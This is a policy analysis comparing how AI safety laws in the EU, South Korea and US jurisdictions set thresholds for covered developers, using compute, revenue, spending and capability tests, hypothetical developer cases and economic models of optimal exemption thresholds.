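Because the maximum fine is the higher of €15 million and 3% of turnover, a provider with €20 million in turnover could be fined up to €15 million, or three-quarters of a year's sales. A provider with €20 billion in turnover could be fined up to €600 million, which is 3%. The smallest providers therefore face the largest possible fines in proportion to turnover. The Commission must consider proportionality when it sets the amount, so it would probably fine a small company much less than the maximum, but that depends on its discretion.

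The same company can face two different maximum fines. Suppose the provider with €20 million in turnover is an SME and sells a chatbot built on its own model. If it fails to tell users that they are talking to a machine, the breach concerns the system, and the maximum fine is €600,000. If it fails to assess the model's systemic risks, which is the more dangerous failure, it gets no SME discount and the maximum is €15 million. The Commission's AI Office supervises both duties.

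Small providers get some flexibility in how they comply. Many providers follow the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, to show that they meet their obligations. The introduction to its safety chapter states that SMEs and small mid-caps should have simpler ways to comply, in proportion to their size and capacity, such as relief from some reporting commitments. This follows from the Act, which requires reporting commitments in such codes to reflect differences in size. But the wording leaves the risk assessment in place, and a code of practice cannot remove a duty that the Act imposes. The recitals to the Omnibus describe the legal effect of these codes as limited.

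The EU thus requires the full risk assessment and makes allowances mainly in paperwork, which is nearly the opposite of the American approach.

### When modifying a model makes a company its provider

Small companies more often adapt someone else's model than train their own. If every adaptation made them providers, thousands of firms would have to document models they had barely changed. The Commission's 2025 guidelines therefore treat a company as the provider of a modified model only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative test is whether the modification takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original.

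If a model was trained with 3.6 × 10^25 operations, a third of that is 1.2 × 10^25. A company that fine-tunes the model with 10^23 operations is far below this level and has no duties as a provider. If the company cannot find out or estimate how much computation the original model took, which is often the case, it compares its own computation with a third of the relevant threshold, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 operations if the original model poses systemic risk and about 3.3 × 10^22 if it does not.

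A company that passes the test has to document only its own changes and the data it used for them. But if the original model poses systemic risk, the company also takes on the safety obligations for the modified model, whatever the company's size.

Because the test is a fraction of the computation used to train the original model, it allows more computation for modifying larger models. A company modifying a model that took 6 × 10^26 operations to train could use almost 2 × 10^26 before exceeding the limit, which is nearly twenty times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The test could also miss a short round of fine-tuning that removes a model's safeguards, because it measures only the amount of computation used. The Commission could still apply the broader criterion of significant change in that case, since the fraction is only indicative.

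The Omnibus did not change this rule, because it exists only in the guidelines. The Commission's edition of the Act, updated to July 2026, still refers readers to them.

### South Korea

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Under its enforcement decree, the safety obligations apply to AI systems that took at least 10^26 operations to train and that also meet criteria on how advanced their technology is and how serious their effects could be. The operator must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and send the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT.

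South Korea's compute threshold matches the American states' figure of 10^26 operations, but the act has no revenue test. A Korean start-up above the threshold that met the other criteria would have the same safety obligations as Samsung. However, the maximum administrative fine under the act is only 30 million won, or around $20,000, and the government announced a grace period of at least a year before it would impose any fines.

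Company size matters in a different part of the act, which requires some foreign companies without a Korean office to appoint a local representative. A company needs one if its total revenue in the previous year was at least 1 trillion won (around $700 million), or if its revenue from AI services was at least 10 billion won (around $7 million). It also needs one if it averaged at least a million daily users in Korea over the last three months of the year.

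A foreign company that meets any one of these tests must appoint a representative in Korea. The user test covers popular free services that earn little. A foreign laboratory with a very large model but few sales and few Korean users could still have safety obligations without having to appoint anyone in Korea whom the ministry could hold responsible for meeting them.

### The thresholds compared

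| Jurisdiction and measure | Number | Who is exempt | From what |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU: training compute, general-purpose models | 10^23 operations (indicative) | Providers of models at or below it | Documentation, copyright and training-data duties |
| EU: training compute, systemic risk | 10^25 operations | Providers of models at or below it, unless the Commission designates the model | Risk assessment and mitigation, incident reports, security duties |
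| EU: compute used to modify a model | One-third of the original's training compute (indicative) | Companies that modify a model with no more than this | Duties of a model provider |
| EU: SME | Fewer than 250 staff, and turnover up to €50 million or balance sheet up to €43 million | SMEs that build or use AI systems | Full paperwork, full assessment fees and the higher maximum fines; no model duties |
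| EU: small mid-cap | Fewer than 750 staff, and turnover up to €150 million or balance sheet up to €129 million | Small mid-caps that build or use AI systems | Full technical documentation and most of the higher maximum fines; no model duties |
| South Korea: training compute | 10^26 operations, plus further criteria | Operators of systems below the threshold or outside the criteria | Risk management, incident monitoring and reports to the ministry |
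| South Korea: size of foreign company | Revenue of 1 trillion won, AI revenue of 10 billion won or a million daily users | Foreign companies below all three | Appointing a local representative |

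## What a threshold should measure

Legislators who write AI safety laws want to know how dangerous a model is and how much regulation its developer can afford. They can't measure either directly, so they use proxies, quantities that are easier to observe and usually correlate with the ones they care about. Compute and capability tests are proxies for danger, revenue and headcount are proxies for what a developer can afford, and AI spending is a partial proxy for both.

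LawAI, a think tank on law and AI, suggested in its comments on the draft California report judging a definition by how closely it tracks risk, how hard it is to circumvent, and how clear and flexible it is. No measure does well on all four. Measures also differ in how early a developer can find out that it is covered.

| Measure | What it stands for | How a regulator can check it | When the developer knows it |
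|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | How capable the model is | Chip records, cloud bills, or the model's size and amount of training data | Before training, as an estimate |
| Revenue | What the developer can afford | Audited accounts and tax returns | Before training, for the previous year |
| Headcount | How many people the developer can spare for compliance | Payroll records | At any time |
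| AI spending | What the developer can afford and how seriously it is pursuing AI | Accounts, once someone has decided which costs count as AI | Before training, from the budget, though a test of past spending takes effect later |
| Assessed capability | How dangerous the model is | Tests by the developer, a government body or an outside evaluator | After training, with rough forecasts before |

### Compute as a first filter

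Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler make the case for compute in a 2024 paper on training compute thresholds. More computation generally makes a model more capable, developers can estimate the amount before they start, and outsiders can check the estimate without seeing the model. Large training runs are also expensive, so a compute threshold spares most small companies without any test of their finances. But Heim and Koessler want regulators to use compute only to identify models that deserve a closer look, and do not think it can show which safeguards a model needs. LawAI similarly calls compute an excellent initial filter and recommends that legislators combine it with capability evaluations, exemptions and tiers.

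A compute threshold is useful as a filter because testing is expensive. If a law applied only to models with dangerous capabilities, someone would have to test every model to find out which ones it covered. Compute gives a rough answer from a figure the developer already has. For this purpose the threshold should be on the low side, because a regulator can exempt a harmless model after examining it, but nobody examines models below the threshold.

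The EU's design comes close to this, since a provider whose model was trained with more than 10^25 operations can argue that the model poses no systemic risk. The American states set a compute threshold ten times higher, and their second test is the developer's revenue, which adds no information about the model. The argument for compute as a filter therefore supports the EU's use of it better than the states'.

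*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses training compute as its example of how a proxy can go wrong. Early rules focused on pre-training, the stage in which a language model learns to predict text. Since then, reinforcement learning and test-time compute (the computation a model uses while working on an answer) have become more important. The American definitions already include reinforcement learning, but neither they nor the EU's include test-time compute.

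A model with 100 billion active parameters needs about 2 × 10^17 operations to generate a million tokens of reasoning, at 2 operations per parameter per token. That is negligible next to a threshold of 10^26 operations, but it may let the model solve problems it would get wrong if it answered immediately. Two models with the same training compute can therefore differ considerably in what they can do.

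Compute is also a poor measure of how dangerous a specialised model is. Brundage and colleagues point out that a system trained on certain kinds of data might be dangerous in one field despite low scores on general tests. A model trained only on biological data might be an example. The state laws and the FRONTIER Act would not cover it, however much compute was used to train it, because they apply only to models trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks.

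The computation needed to reach a given level of capability also tends to fall as methods improve, so a fixed threshold misses more models with that capability over time. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in 2025, it called 10^26 operations an acceptable starting point but warned that some powerful models might not be covered. The following June it proposed 10^25. The U.S. House text of the FRONTIER Act would require a Commerce Department official to aim to cover every developer whose activities present catastrophic risk, but would let the official only raise the thresholds, not lower them.

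### Revenue and headcount

Revenue is easy to check, and a developer knows the previous year's figure before it starts training, but revenue has little to do with how dangerous a model is. *More on SB 53*, a newsletter post written while the California bill was before the legislature, argues that the exemption contradicts the bill's own rationale. If a model is dangerous because of its size and power, it is no safer when a small start-up trains it. The post opposes the bill's requirements for companies of any size, but this criticism should concern the bill's supporters more than its opponents.

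California's threshold counts all of a company's sales, not only those from AI. *More on SB 53* cites an estimate that about 9,100 American companies had sales above $500 million in 2024, including banks, hospital systems and retailers. Any of them would become a large frontier developer by training one model above 10^26 operations, which gives them a reason to license a model instead. The post concedes that nearly all of them would license one anyway, because training a frontier model is expensive and difficult.

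Outsourcing may be a bigger problem. A large company could pay a small one to train a model for it, and the small company would have only reduced duties. Whether the large company would have any duties depends on the wording of the law. California's definition covers anyone who has "trained, or initiated the training of" a frontier model, and a regulator could argue that a customer who commissions a model has initiated its training.

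A test based only on AI revenue would leave out most of the 9,100 companies, but it is harder to apply. If a software company adds an AI assistant to its office programs and raises the subscription price by a tenth, its AI revenue could be the extra tenth, the whole subscription or something in between. Auditors have no settled way to count revenue from such bundles, and the company would prefer the lowest figure.

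Headcount is the crudest of the financial proxies, although the EU uses it in its size classes. It indicates whether a company can spare someone to write a safety framework. But AI laboratories employ few people relative to their spending, and a company can reduce its headcount further by using contractors. Headcount may also become less informative as AI systems automate AI research and development, which Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* describes as already happening. A laboratory that needs fewer researchers to build the same model would look smaller, but the model would be just as dangerous.

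### AI spending and the case for regulating companies

Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan, in a paper for the Carnegie Endowment (2025), argue that frontier AI rules should apply to a company because of its own characteristics rather than those of a particular model, an approach usually called entity-based regulation. The rules could apply once a company's annual spending on AI research and development, or on computing, reaches a certain amount. The duties would also concern the company's procedures and activities more than its individual models. Ball and Ramakrishnan still see a place for rules about models and their uses, but a smaller one than in most existing proposals.

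One argument for basing the threshold on the company rather than the model is that many safety duties already concern the company. A developer normally has one security team and one whistleblower channel, however many models it builds. Brundage and colleagues add that risk depends on a company's computing hardware and governance as well as its models, and that a model can cause harm even if nobody outside the company uses it. They therefore want auditors to examine the whole organisation.

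An entity-based threshold is also harder to avoid by dividing training among several models. A company that trains ten separate models with 9 × 10^25 operations each uses 9 × 10^26 in total, but has no duties under the state laws because no single model passes 10^26. A threshold based on the company's total computing over the year would cover it, so an entity-based threshold need not be financial.

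A company with a small budget can still build a dangerous model, as the California report warns. Ball and Ramakrishnan's spending trigger would miss such a company even if its model exceeded every compute threshold in force. The trigger could also cover companies that pose little risk of the relevant kind, such as a carmaker that spends $1 billion a year on self-driving software and never trains a general-purpose model. If a large developer publishes its model's weights, other companies can modify the model without spending enough to be covered.

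These objections tell against using spending alone. They have much less force against a rule that combines it with a test of the model, which would at least leave the carmaker out. Anthropic (2026) proposed such a combination in its *Advanced AI Framework*, published in June. The framework would apply to a developer that meets both of these conditions:

- it develops models that require more than 10^25 operations to train;
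- it earns more than $500 million a year in AI-derived revenue, adjusted for inflation, or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

The "or" in the second condition is the main difference from the FRONTIER Act, which requires a developer to meet both a revenue test and a spending test to enter a higher tier. Anthropic's version covers a rich laboratory with no sales. But it has no lower tier, so a developer that does not meet the financial test has no duties, even if its model took 10^27 operations to train.

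Spending has its own problems as a measure. It depends on prices, so a laboratory that buys computing at half the usual price can use twice as much before it passes the threshold. A test of past spending is also slow to cover new laboratories. One that spends $1.5 billion a year would take eight months to reach the FRONTIER Act's $1 billion. Training a model with 2 × 10^26 operations takes about 140 million chip-hours at 4 × 10^14 operations a second, or roughly $280 million at $2 an hour. The laboratory could afford that from its budget for the first three months.

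### Assessed capability

A threshold based on what a model can do would be closest to the purpose of these laws. In their auditing proposal, Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI by capability, as general-purpose models and systems no more than a year behind the state of the art on a broad set of tests. A similar definition from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, covers general-purpose models that outperform every model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months.

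Both definitions are relative, so a model can leave the category without changing. A model that could help someone build a biological weapon in 2026 could still do so in 2028, when it might be well over a year behind the leaders. The number of systems covered would also depend on how fast the leaders are improving, as Brundage and colleagues acknowledge. An absolute standard, such as a set score on a test of hacking skill, would avoid both problems, but someone would have to maintain the test as models improved.

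The more basic problem with capability thresholds is that test results come too late for duties such as protecting the weights during training. These thresholds also give developers a reason to test less thoroughly, because test results depend on how much effort testers put into drawing out a model's abilities.

Independent testers could reduce that problem, but there are few of them. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that specialised non-profits and government institutes had only a few hundred full-time staff working on frontier AI safety evaluation. Those staff could assess the leading developers' models, but they could hardly assess every fine-tuned model.

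This is why regulators often fall back on proxies, which Brundage and colleagues describe as easier to administer and more predictable for companies. They suggest two ways to limit the resulting errors. A law could set several thresholds, one for general capability and others for particular dangers, and apply when any one of them is met. Or regulators with technical knowledge could quickly exempt developers that a proxy had covered by mistake. Exemptions help only with models the proxy covers, so they work best with a low threshold. Anthropic likewise starts with compute in its framework, but says a capability threshold may make sense later if dangerous models become cheaper to train.

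### Four developers under four sets of rules

The table uses four hypothetical developers to show how much the choice of measure matters. It assumes that the model listed for each developer is the largest it has trained.

| Developer | State laws | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's framework | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: no revenue, $1.5 billion a year in AI spending, 2 × 10^26 model | Reduced duties | Lowest tier | All duties | All safety obligations, once the model is on the EU market |
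| B: $600 million a year in AI revenue, 2 × 10^25 model | Out of scope | Out of scope | All duties | All safety obligations, unless it rebuts the presumption |
| C: retailer with $40 billion a year in revenue, $200 million in AI spending over three years, 1.2 × 10^26 model | All duties | Lowest tier | Probably out of scope | All safety obligations, if the model is on the EU market |
| D: start-up that adds 10^24 operations to another company's 10^26 open model | Probably out of scope | Unclear, probably out of scope | Out of scope | No duties as a model provider |

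Developer A has reduced duties under the state laws because their financial test considers only revenue. Under the FRONTIER Act, a company is a "large frontier developer" only if it meets both a spending and a revenue threshold, and A meets only the first. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a LessWrong post, credits the bill with closing a loophole for laboratories that have plenty of capital and no revenue, but the bill closes it only partly. The June draft set a minimum revenue even for ordinary "frontier developers", as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes, so A would have had no duties as a frontier developer. A now has to publish transparency reports and report incidents, but it still needs no safety framework or audit.

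Anthropic's framework covers A if the $1.5 billion counts as research and development. Most of it probably does, since A has no customers to serve, but the framework does not specify how to treat equipment. Suppose A spends $1 billion of its annual budget on chips, and its accountants spread the cost of each purchase over five years. In the first year, its accounts would show $200 million for chips and $500 million for everything else, a total below the threshold. The FRONTIER Act avoids this problem by counting money when a company pays it or becomes liable for it, however the company accounts for it.

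**Developer B**, by contrast, has a successful business built on a model that took a fifth of the computation required by the American compute threshold. Neither the state laws nor the FRONTIER Act would apply to it, however much it earned. In the EU and under Anthropic's framework, it would have the same safety duties as the largest laboratories. Even if its estimate of training compute were 30% too high, the true figure would be about 1.5 × 10^25, still above the lower threshold. But its revenue of $600 million is close enough to the $500 million threshold that how revenue from bundled products is counted could decide whether Anthropic's framework applies.

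**Developer C** is subject to every duty in the states because of the income from its shops. That income is evidence that C can afford a safety framework, which is a reasonable ground for requiring one, but it has no bearing on whether C's model is more dangerous than A's. Under the FRONTIER Act, C would have to spend five times as much on AI to leave the lowest tier.

Anthropic's framework probably exempts C, which spends an average of $67 million a year on AI. But the framework does not define "AI-derived revenue". If purchases through an AI shopping assistant count, an assistant that handled just 1.25% of the retailer's sales would bring in $500 million. In the EU, whether C is covered depends mainly on how it uses the model. Offering a chatbot to European shoppers would probably count as putting the model on the market, but using the model only to plan deliveries between the retailer's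 warehouses might not.

C's compute is also close enough to the American threshold for measurement error to matter. If an estimate of 1.2 × 10^26 is accurate to within 30%, the true figure could be anywhere from 0.84 to 1.56 × 10^26. The state definitions include no margin of error, so two honest engineers could disagree about whether C is a frontier developer.

**Developer D** is the hardest case to classify from the wording of the state definitions, which count computing for "the original training run" and for later modifications that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". If the original run counts no matter who carried it out, D's total is 1.01 × 10^26 operations and it is a frontier developer. If only D's own work counts, its total is 10^24, a hundredth of the threshold.

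*More on SB 53* takes the second view because another part of California's definition describes the developer as a person who "has used, or intends to use" the required computation. A reader commented that the sentence about the original run seems to support the first view. The second view is more plausible, because under the first, anyone who fine-tuned a large open model for an hour on one chip would have to file incident reports with the state. But the second view would let a company with billions in revenue add 9 × 10^25 operations to someone else's model, nearly doubling its training, and remain out of scope.

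The FRONTIER Act is less clear because its definition of a frontier developer lacks the words "has used, or intends to use". The definition covers an entity that has trained a frontier model, which arguably includes a start-up that fine-tunes one. The sponsors' summary, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Rep. Trahan's office, 2026), counts the original run and any later substantial modification toward the total computation, but doesn't specify who must have carried them out. The bill also defines a "substantial modification" as a significant change in how a developer deploys a model, such as releasing its weights. That makes sense for deciding when a new transparency report is due, but is a strange way to decide which computation to count. The ambiguity could be expensive for D, because any frontier developer can face penalties under the bill.

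Anthropic's framework does not require an answer to this question. Adding 10^24 operations costs about $1.4 million at $2 per chip-hour, and a start-up on that scale falls below the financial threshold either way. The EU's one-third rule also does not cover D, since D would have to add more than 3.3 × 10^25 operations, or 3.3 × 10^24 if it did not know how much computation the original took. The Commission could still treat D's change as significant for another reason, such as removing the model's safeguards.

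### The dispute over 10^25

Anthropic's thresholds became a political issue in October 2026. Politico reported on 16 October that the company had been showing lawmakers a draft bill, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. The leaked draft is known as AEGIS. A day later David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, asked on X whether 10^25 operations was still the frontier. He wrote that some of the draft's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but predicted that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026).

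Sacks argued again on 30 November that the proposed threshold of 10²⁵ FLOPs is too low, at about a hundredth of the 10²⁷ operations associated with leading models. He said smaller firms and independent developers would bear costs that richer laboratories could absorb more easily (EconoTimes, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, 2026).

A law whose only test was whether a model took more than 10^25 operations to train would cover a growing list of companies. Some would be start-ups, because many start-ups can afford the $14 million or so that a training run of that size costs. Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a database of AI models, had identified more than 30 models above 10^25 by June 2025. Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning forecast that year that the total would reach between 103 and 306 by the end of 2028, with between 45 and 148 models above 10^26.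 The number of developers is smaller, because the leading companies have each trained several of these models.

The June framework's second test limits the effect of lowering the compute threshold. A company that spent $1 billion on computing at $2 an hour could perform about 7 × 10^26 operations, roughly seventy times the compute threshold of 10^25. Most companies that meet the spending test could therefore easily exceed 10^25, and could exceed 10^26 too. Lowering the threshold matters mainly for companies like B, which earn a lot from AI with a model of modest size. Some of these are young, fast-growing firms that people in Silicon Valley would still call start-ups, but they are a small minority, and with $500 million in revenue they can afford to comply.

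*Congress Moves at Tech Pace* estimates that the FRONTIER Act's top tier would cover roughly five companies. Anthropic's test would presumably cover more, since its financial thresholds are far lower, but still far less than most of Silicon Valley.

Whether this answers Sacks depends on whether AEGIS repeats the financial test, and the published accounts of the draft don't settle that. An Anthropic spokesperson told Reuters that the bill represents the framework's proposals, according to CNA. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, said it translates the framework's ideas into legislative language, in a statement reproduced in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Both descriptions suggest that the bill includes the test. But *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a summary by the law firm Baker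 Botts, attributes the $500 million and $1 billion figures to the framework and says only that the bill applies to "covered developers". Neither CNA nor Baker Botts quotes the bill's definition of that term.

Sacks's objection is valid if the clause contains only the compute threshold. If it contains both tests, his prediction could come true only if hundreds of companies earned $500 million in AI revenue or spent $1 billion on AI research. That is possible over a decade of rapid growth, and the inflation adjustment would do little to prevent it.

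Because of the word "eventually", it also matters who could change the threshold later. The June framework recommends that an agency review the criteria at least once a year. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, found the draft's rulemaking powers almost non-existent compared with those in the FRONTIER Act. If that applies to the thresholds too, only Congress could raise the 10^25 threshold as training became cheaper, and Sacks's argument would be stronger for the future than it is now.

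Anthropic has since said it will revise the draft, Stanciuc (2026) reported on 20 October in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. The pressure came mostly from safety advocates, who thought the bill was too weak. Cimino grouped their criticisms under preemption, the power to block models, the level of harm that counts as catastrophic, and lessons from the summer's security incidents. The size of the developers covered was not among them.

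## Compliance costs and where to draw the line

Suppose a safety law costs each developer it covers $1 million a year, enough for three or four specialists to write the framework, assess models and answer the regulator's questions. A company with $5 million in revenue would spend 20% of it on compliance, which could easily exceed its profit. The share falls to 2% at $50 million in revenue and 0.2% at $500 million, the states' threshold. This heavier burden on small firms is the main economic argument for exempting them, but it is incomplete because a rule that is expensive for a small company may still prevent more harm than it costs.

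### Why much of the cost is fixed

In *Does Size Matter?*, a 2004 law article on small-business exemptions, Bradford attributes small firms' higher compliance costs per unit to costs that do not grow with the firm. Reading a new regulation and working out what it requires takes as long at a small company as at a large one. Designing forms and setting up a record-keeping system are similar. Other costs do grow with the firm, such as the time spent recording each new employee's details. Large firms often pay less per unit for these too, because they can hire a full-time specialist, while in a small business the owner may do the paperwork.

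AI safety duties impose both fixed costs and costs that recur with each model. A safety framework is mostly a fixed cost, but developers also have to assess risks and publish a report for each new frontier model. Audits involve both kinds of cost too. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to periodically review things that change slowly, such as governance and safety culture, and to do extra reviews after a major release or a serious incident. The number of extra reviews would depend on how often a developer releases models, which has little to do with its revenue.

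Small firms can sometimes gain economies of scale by buying from outside specialists. Bradford gives the example of standard pension plans, which specialist firms sold to small employers for less than an individually designed plan would cost. A consultancy could sell standard safety frameworks in the same way, though a standard framework might fit an unusual model badly.

Measuring compliance costs against revenue also exaggerates the burden on a developer funded mainly by investors. For the start-up that earns $20 million a year and has spent $150 million on computing, a $1 million compliance cost is 5% of revenue but less than 1% of its computing bill. At $2 per chip-hour, a year of compliance would add less than 1% to the cost of a training run of 10^26 operations and about 7% to the cost of one of 10^25. The fixed-cost argument is therefore fairly weak for developers above the American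 compute threshold and stronger for those just above the European one.

### The basic rule

A law should cover a developer when

H > C + R

where H is the expected harm that the developer's compliance averts, C is what compliance costs the developer, and R is what it costs the regulator to supervise it. All three are annual amounts. H is the harm averted, not all the harm the developer might cause, so it is zero for a dangerous company whose safety framework would change nothing.

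Bradford turns this comparison into a size threshold. In the simplest version, regulating a firm costs a fixed amount FC plus an amount α for each dollar of the firm's size S, and the benefit is β for each dollar of size. Exempting the firm is better when

FC + α × S > β × S

Rearranging gives the threshold:

S < FC / (β − α)

Suppose that covering a developer has fixed costs of $1.5 million a year, of which the developer pays $1 million and the regulator $500,000. Suppose also that compliance costs a further 0.1% of revenue and averts harm worth 0.5% of revenue. The net benefit before fixed costs is 0.4% of revenue, so the threshold is $1.5 million divided by 0.004, or $375 million. Covering a developer with $100 million in revenue would cost $1.6 million and avert $500,000 of harm, so the law should exempt it. Covering one with $500 million in revenue would cost $2 million and avert $2.5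 million of harm.

The threshold is very sensitive to β, the harm that compliance averts as a share of revenue. If β is 0.3%, the threshold doubles to $750 million, and if β is 1%, it falls to about $167 million. Bradford concedes that the benefits of regulation are much harder to measure than the costs, so a legislator could defend almost any threshold in this range.

Exemptions have costs of their own. The regulator has to check who qualifies, companies have to work out their own status, and some will rearrange their business to stay exempt. If these costs come to $300,000 a year for each exempt firm, the threshold in the example drops from $375 million to $300 million. If they are high enough, exempting nobody is best. They are probably relatively high for AI laws, because it is hard to count training compute or divide revenue between products.

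Bradford also argues that a rule should not exempt small firms simply because it would put them out of business. Even if a firm closes, society gains from covering it when the harm averted exceeds the cost, including the lost value of what the firm would have produced. The relevant cost is that of the firm's cheapest response, which may be a merger. In his example, complying separately would cost each of five small firms 100 and bring a benefit of 90, which favors an exemption if merging is ignored. If the five merged at a cost of 50, the merged firm could comply for 350 and bring a benefit of 450, for a net gain of 50.

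A start-up that could not afford a safety framework might sell itself to a larger developer or license a model from one. That would leave fewer independent developers, and Bradford counts lost competition among the drawbacks of a merger. The loss could be large in an industry with few leading companies.

### What the VAT threshold adds

Tax economists have studied a similar problem. Most countries require a business to charge value-added tax only when its turnover exceeds a threshold. Keen and Mintz (2004), in *The optimal threshold for a value-added tax*, derived a simple rule for setting it by weighing tax revenue against the costs of collection. Kanbur and Keen (2014), in *Thresholds, Informality, and Partitions of Compliance*, explain the reasoning. Raising the threshold slightly frees a business with turnover Z from a tax at rate T. The government loses T × Z in revenue but saves its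 administrative cost N, while the business keeps T × Z and saves its compliance cost K. A dollar is worth more to society in the government's hands, say δ dollars, or there would be no reason to tax at all. The threshold is right when the loss equals the gains:

δ × T × Z = δ × N + K + T × Z

Solving for Z gives

Z = (δ × N + K) / ((δ − 1) × T)

With a tax rate of 20%, a δ of 1.2, administrative costs of $100 and compliance costs of $500 per business, the threshold is $620 divided by 0.04, or $15,500. This version ignores the tax that businesses pay on their own purchases.

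When taxpayers fund an AI regulator, its costs should count for more than the developer's. With a weight (δ) of 1.2, the $500,000 in the earlier example counts as $600,000. Fees change this calculation by shifting costs from taxpayers to developers, and New York already charges large frontier developers a share of its regulator's costs.

The analogy with VAT exemptions fails for the smallest firms. A government loses little by exempting a business with almost no turnover, because that business would owe almost no VAT, but an AI laboratory with no turnover may still have trained a dangerous model.

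Governments sometimes cite such rules without following them. *The Optimal Threshold for GST on Imported Goods* (Creedy, 2016) examines New Zealand's practice of not collecting its 15% sales tax on imports when the charge was below $60, which exempted goods worth less than $400. The customs service explained that collecting smaller sums would cost more than it raised. On that reasoning, the threshold should equal the cost of processing one consignment divided by the tax rate, so $400 implied a processing cost of $60, which Creedy thought unrealistically high. When the tax rate rose from 12.5% in 2010, the threshold should have fallen under this rule, but the government raised the minimum charge from $50 to $60 and kept the threshold at $400.

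California's $500 million, a concession to the bill's opponents, has even less behind it.

### Separate thresholds for separate duties

So far the choice has been between full coverage and none. Brock and Evans (1985), in *The Economics of Regulatory Tiering*, showed that when compliance has economies of scale, lighter rules for small firms can make some people better off and nobody worse off. They modelled regulation as a tax on harmful activity, which is quite different from a duty to publish a safety framework. Bradford extends the idea to ordinary rules by giving each tier its own costs and benefits.

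A legislator can therefore apply the basic rule to one duty at a time. Suppose incident reporting costs a developer and the regulator $50,000 a year together, and an annual audit costs $2 million. Reporting is worth requiring from any developer if it averts more than $50,000 of expected harm a year. An audit has to avert forty times as much. This is a good argument for the states' lower tier, which still requires incident reporting.

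Tiers can be based on how advanced a developer's AI is instead of on its revenue. Brundage and colleagues recommend a basic level of auditing for frontier AI in general and a deeper level for the companies closest to the state of the art. At the deeper level, auditors see more confidential information and rely less on what the company tells them. A developer with a leading model but little revenue would get the deeper audit.

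Bradford reports that Brock and Evans also saw drawbacks in tiering, arguing that it keeps some inefficient small firms in business at a net loss to society and encourages larger firms to become inefficiently small.

### When firms change size to become exempt

Kaplow (2017), in *Optimal Regulation with Exemptions*, models how firms adjust their output in response to an exemption threshold. In his model, every firm's production causes harm, but regulated firms cause less per unit. Firms must comply if their output exceeds a limit. The most productive firms exceed it and comply, a middle group holds its output exactly at the limit to stay exempt, and the rest would produce less than the limit anyway.

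If the government raises the exemption limit a little, some regulated firms will cut production to become exempt. For example, if a firm cuts production from 100 units causing $1 of harm each to 40 units causing $2 each, total harm falls from $100 to $80, even though the firm has stopped complying. If each unregulated unit causes $3 of harm instead, the total rises to $120. Firms that were already holding production at the old limit also expand, and all of their extra output is unregulated.

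Compliance costs do not appear directly in this calculation. A firm that is only just willing to switch saves exactly as much on compliance as it loses in profit from lower sales. These amounts cancel for both the firm and society, leaving only the change in harm. Compliance costs still influence which firms switch, but Kaplow shows that higher costs do not necessarily justify a higher exemption, and that the best exemption can be zero however expensive compliance is.

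This weakens the usual argument that thresholds should be raised because compliance is expensive. But Kaplow's model ties harm to output, so applying it to AI takes some care. A developer that gives up sales to stay below $500 million in revenue still has the same AI model, so the worst harm it could cause may not fall. A developer that trains a smaller model to stay below a compute threshold probably reduces the danger. Kaplow's reason for tolerating firms that shrink to stay exempt therefore supports compute thresholds better than revenue thresholds.

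### A small chance of a very large harm

Leaving aside the costs of running an exemption, Bradford concludes that some exemption is efficient whether small firms cause a disproportionately large or small share of harm. His proof relies on the benefit of regulating a firm shrinking to zero as the firm does. That is reasonable for pollution, since a factory with no output emits nothing, but doubtful for a model that could help someone build a biological weapon, because the danger does not depend on how much the developer earns.

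To allow for this, add to the benefit an amount H₀ that is the same for every developer of such a model, whatever its revenue. The threshold becomes

S < (FC − H₀) / (β − α)

With the earlier numbers, an H₀ of $1 million lowers the threshold from $375 million to $125 million. If H₀ is $1.5 million or more, the law should not exempt any developer of such a model, even one with no revenue.

H₀ is the damage from a catastrophe multiplied by how much compliance reduces its annual probability. The table gives the reduction at which H₀ equals $1.5 million.

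| Damage from one catastrophe | Reduction in annual probability needed |
|---|---|
| $1 billion | 1 in 670 |
| $10 billion | 1 in 6,700 |
| $100 billion | 1 in 67,000 |

The first row corresponds to the property damage in California's definition of a catastrophic risk. A reduction of 1 in 670 is a lot to expect from one company's safety framework. A catastrophe on the scale of a serious epidemic could easily cost more than $100 billion, and the framework would then need to achieve only a very small reduction.

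Covering a developer is worthwhile only if the safety framework averts more expected harm than it costs. Suppose a developer has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing $100 billion in damage. The expected harm is $10 million a year, more than six times the cost of covering the developer. If the framework reduces the probability by a tenth, it averts only $1 million, which is less than that cost, and an exemption is the better choice. If it reduces the probability by a fifth, it averts $2 million, and the law should cover the developer. So two people who agree about the danger can disagree about the exemption because they disagree about how well safety frameworks work.

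This reasoning doesn't justify covering everyone either. If regulating a hobbyist who adapts a small model reduced the annual chance of a $100 billion catastrophe by 1 in 100 million, it would avert $1,000 of expected harm a year, far less than the cost. A compute threshold is a rough way to exempt such developers.

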